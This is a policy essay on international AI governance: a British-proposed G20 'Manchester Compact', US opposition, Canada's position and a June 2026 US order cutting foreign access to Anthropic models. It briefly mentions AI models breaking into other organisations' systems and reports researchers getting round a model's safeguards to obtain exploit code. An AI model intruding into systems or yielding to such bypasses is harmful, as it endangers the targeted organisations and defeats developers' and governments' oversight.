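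Trump cannot have been replying to Burnham's speech, because Burnham had not given it yet. He was more likely responding to the UN, whose secretary-general, António Guterres, had called that day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reported that Guterres compared it to the way Cold War rivals had handled nuclear weapons. An agreement among G20 governments, each applying the rules at home, would be much more limited than a UN body with inspectors. But Trump said "any attempt", which could include a G20 agreement, and Burnham's phrase about a single set of global standards is unlikely to reassure a president who dislikes globalist schemes.

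The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a third proposal, that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model together, so that nobody would have to be a vassal of a great power. This is much closer to Carney's Davos argument than to Burnham's offer to help the United States and China agree, because Macron wanted to depend less on both.

### What the Manchester Compact would contain

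On 30 November, the day AISI published its letter on the growing risks, Burnham set out what he wanted the G20 to agree. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact. In slightly plainer words:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks;
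- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee what the first promise describes, so a government could sign it in good faith and have no way of keeping it. The fourth is so broad that almost any government could say it already complies.

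The second and third are where an agreement could have practical effect. A rule on incidents could define which events a company must report, how soon and to whom. When models from several American companies broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the companies chose when to disclose it. A rule on outside checks could set what access experts get and whether they see a model before its release. Britain has no such legal requirement, so it would be asking other countries to accept more than its own Parliament has yet imposed.

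AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman within days.

### The road through Miami

The United States chairs the G20 until the end of 2026 and has used that position to push in the opposite direction. On 1 September, Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that a White House official had said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

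The United States largely got its way within the week. G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted the "Carolina Principles", which favour innovation, existing regulators for each sector, and rules about demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. All the members backed them, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Britain and Canada are both members. The ministers also produced their own compact, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), on productivity, industry and the workforce.

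Three weeks before Burnham called for common international standards on frontier AI, his government endorsed the Carolina Principles, which work against such standards. How much this weakens the Manchester Compact depends on how the compact is drafted. AISI already exists, so a promise to let existing institutes test models would not require a new regulator, and companies could send incident reports to existing agencies. The principles' preference for demonstrated harm is harder to reconcile with the compact. Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself beyond human control, and nobody can demonstrate that harm until it has happened. An American negotiator who wants to remove the first guardrail could cite the principles and Britain's signature.

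The unanimity in North Carolina, however, was probably weaker than it looked. TechRepublic called it a fragile détente, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, who raised the dangers of rogue models at the meeting, remarked that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries". Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, described a US administration that wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while it was divided at home.

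Politico published an account of Burnham's difficulties in early December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of it, lists the diplomatic obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies, strains inside the British government and very little time. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. When he called the speed of change unbelievable, some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful on WhatsApp. This is gossip, but it could affect whether other governments think he has mastered the subject. According to this account, Britain must first get consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four guardrails.

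Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. At the London summit of April 2009, during the financial crisis, Brown persuaded members to agree on a large rescue package and create the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. The board agrees standards that each country applies through its own regulators, but it has no power to make law. Burnham would need roughly the same arrangement for AI. Carney knows how the board works better than any other G20 leader, because he chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

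But Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks. By April 2009 banks had already failed in the United States and Britain, so nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real, and the new American president, Barack Obama, wanted a joint response.

Enikos's headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which suggests that countries that want the Compact could sign it even if others refuse. G20 leaders set a precedent in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration that covered AI without the United States, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes. The absence of the United States does little to weaken a declaration about AI and development, but it would leave most frontier developers outside an agreement on how they develop their models. The signatories could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, and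 any developer would be reluctant to give up the combined market of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and India. Britain and Canada would then be pursuing the middle-power strategy instead of acting as brokers.

### Where Canada stands

Canada has publicly backed international control of AI. On 21 September, the day before Burnham's speech, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for such control, and Teknisk Ukeblad lists Canada, Germany and Ireland among the more than 20 countries that joined. This appears to be the call that Carney signed and the two governments cited when they renewed their AI security partnership in October. Canada then joined a multilateral declaration on AI safety in November. None of this conflicts with Burnham's four guardrails, and the second and third fit well with the Canadian and British institutes' existing joint work.

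At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Anonymous sources told CNBC that Carney agreed the United States could lead such a coalition, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* repeats their account. Carney's office did not immediately respond to CNBC, and the lunch produced no commitments.

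If the account is right, Carney was open to a plan that differs from Burnham's on the most important point. A broker has to keep China in the talks, while Amodei's coalition would have been partly directed against it. The plan also seems at odds with Carney's Davos speech, in which he warned against negotiating from weakness with a hegemon. Perhaps he thought that allies inside an American coalition would at least get reliable access to the models. That mattered in the week of the lunch, because Washington had just cut Canada off from two of them. "Could lead" was also mild wording to agree to in front of the American president.

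Carney has been more consistent about reducing Canada's own exposure. On 4 June he launched a $2.3 billion national strategy, "AI for All", which includes computing infrastructure under Canadian control and a national supercomputer. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that the strategy treats dependence on foreign cloud companies as a vulnerability. The strategy would also raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Unless many of those businesses choose Canadian or freely downloadable models, this increase will make Canada more dependent on American companies.

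### The case for a broker

The argument behind Burnham's offer has four steps:

1. Dangers from AI cross borders, so no country can protect itself just by regulating the companies on its own soil.
2. The United States and China have most of the leading companies and distrust each other, so each suspects that a rule proposed by the other is a trick to slow it down.
3. Some other countries are on working terms with both and know enough about AI to write sensible rules.
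4. Those countries can therefore draft rules that both great powers accept.

The first step is sound for the risks that matter most here, because someone in one country can use a model made in a second to attack a hospital in a third. The British think tank Chatham House argues in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that shared risks to health, nuclear security and finance require at least some global governance, such as information sharing and emergency channels between governments.

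Plenty of evidence also supports the second. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) makes the point in its title. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax that helps China, and in 2025 China proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

The third step is the weakest. Britain did succeed in getting both the United States and China to sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It also has AISI, and it commissioned the International AI Safety Report. But being "America's closest ally", as Burnham put it, helps Britain in Washington while giving Beijing a reason to be suspicious. In 2020 Britain banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G mobile networks after American sanctions on the company. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration,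 while the United States and Britain refused. Both decisions would presumably make Chinese officials less willing to accept Britain as neutral.

Canada would also struggle in that role because of its close intelligence and defence ties to the United States. Norway or Singapore might find it easier to convince Beijing, though neither has an institute with AISI's resources.

Even if both great powers trusted the broker completely, the fourth step would not follow. A broker can help when two sides want a deal but can't work out the wording or don't want to be seen making the first move. It can do very little when one side prefers no deal, as Trump seemed to in his speech.

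### Objections and replies

Trump's speech is a poor guide to his government's actions, which is the best reply to the point about his refusal. Chatham House observed in July that Washington was regulating powerful AI in ways it had previously indicated it wouldn't. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government asked companies to submit models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release, and OpenAI reportedly released GPT-5.6 to a small group first at the government's request. The White House Accord followed in late September. Trump's officials evidently accept some control over frontier AI as long as they hold it. The United States might therefore sign a Compact that left enforcement to each government, but it would not sign one with an international inspectorate.

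Another objection is that the United States and China can talk to each other directly, so they may not need a third government to carry messages. Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 20 September, two days before Burnham offered his services, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for telling each other about AI concerns, as Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported.

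This is a serious problem for Britain as a go-between, but less so for Britain as a drafter of rules. A channel for warnings could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not settle how to test a model or what counts as an incident. Talks between two powers also leave out everyone else's interests. Washington and Beijing might, for instance, agree to keep dangerous models to themselves, which could improve safety but leave a British hospital without the best tools for finding security flaws in its software.

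In the nuclear precedent that Guterres invoked, Ireland, a small neutral country, proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958 and won unanimous support for a resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated most of the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and submitted identical drafts in 1967. Ireland had kept the subject on the agenda, but the great powers wrote the rules when it suited them. If the Manchester Compact did as much for AI as Ireland did for non-proliferation, it would be an achievement, although the treaty's final terms also allowed the great powers to keep their own weapons.

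The most serious objection is that Britain depends on American technology. AISI's knowledge is Britain's main qualification for shaping international AI rules, and much of it comes from testing American models before release, which the companies allow voluntarily and the White House can interrupt. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, McBride reasons that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that foreign institutes need early access to that asset.

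McBride may be too pessimistic. AISI finds flaws that the companies want to fix, which gives them a reason to keep it involved, and the White House reversed its September hold on the institute's access after a few weeks. AISI can also test any model whose weights are public, including many of the best Chinese ones, without permission. Still, an institute that needs American permission to test American companies' closed models will struggle to convince China that it is impartial, and the events of June 2026 showed how quickly it can lose that permission.

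### The loss of access in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. There were around 50 of these organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

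Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order, issued on national security grounds, to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

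The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, but officials were not persuaded. According to an account carried by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, one official said that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company. It is unclear from the public record who was right about the danger, but Anthropic's case on the capability itself looks fairly strong, because it named eight older models that could reproduce the demonstration.

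The dispute ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with Washington.

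The damage was small for most people in Britain and Canada. The models were three days old when they disappeared, so few businesses can have come to rely on them, and Anthropic's earlier models and its rivals' products still worked. But Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court because members of its development team in Canada had lost access, SC Magazine UK reported. It was more worrying that defenders lost Mythos, which they had been using to find weaknesses before attackers did.

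The ban was much worse politically. Starmer, then still prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption. Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the American government then barred British people from using it. If America's closest ally could not get an exemption for itself, it is hard to see how it could persuade Washington to accept a rule that Washington disliked. Published accounts of how the ban ended discuss Anthropic, its filter and American officials, but describe no role for allied governments.

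Carney, who was visiting Ireland that weekend, called the episode "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models", and said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He also compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and spoke of "model risk", a banking term for the risk of losing money because a mathematical model is wrong. That risk is greatest when many banks use the same model. The comparison fits the danger of many users relying on the same few models, but it fits the cause less well, because the models failed in 2008, whereas in June 2026 a government turned off models that worked.

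That difference matters for the remedy, because a second American supplier protects against a technical fault at the first but not against a US government order covering both. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on companies' commercial contracts. Such guarantees would be worth having, but the United States would almost certainly insist on a national security exception, as it does in trade agreements, and it cited national security in June.

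A model that nobody abroad can switch off, such as one of Cohere's or one with downloadable weights, would be a surer protection. It would be less capable than the best American models, and running it at scale would still require chips that are mostly designed in America and subject to American export law. Macron's joint model would have the same weakness. For many uses, though, a somewhat weaker model that stays available is good enough. A Canadian hospital could normally use the best American model and keep the other as a backup.

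Britain and Canada do have some leverage, because the ban also hurt the United States. Brookings argues that the cut-off strengthened a distrust of American technology that was already driving other countries to build their own, and counts some 46 countries investing public money in about 135 such projects. The Trump administration wants the world to run on American AI, which becomes less likely with every customer who starts looking for an alternative. Carney and Burnham can make that point to the White House with more authority if they have an alternative themselves.
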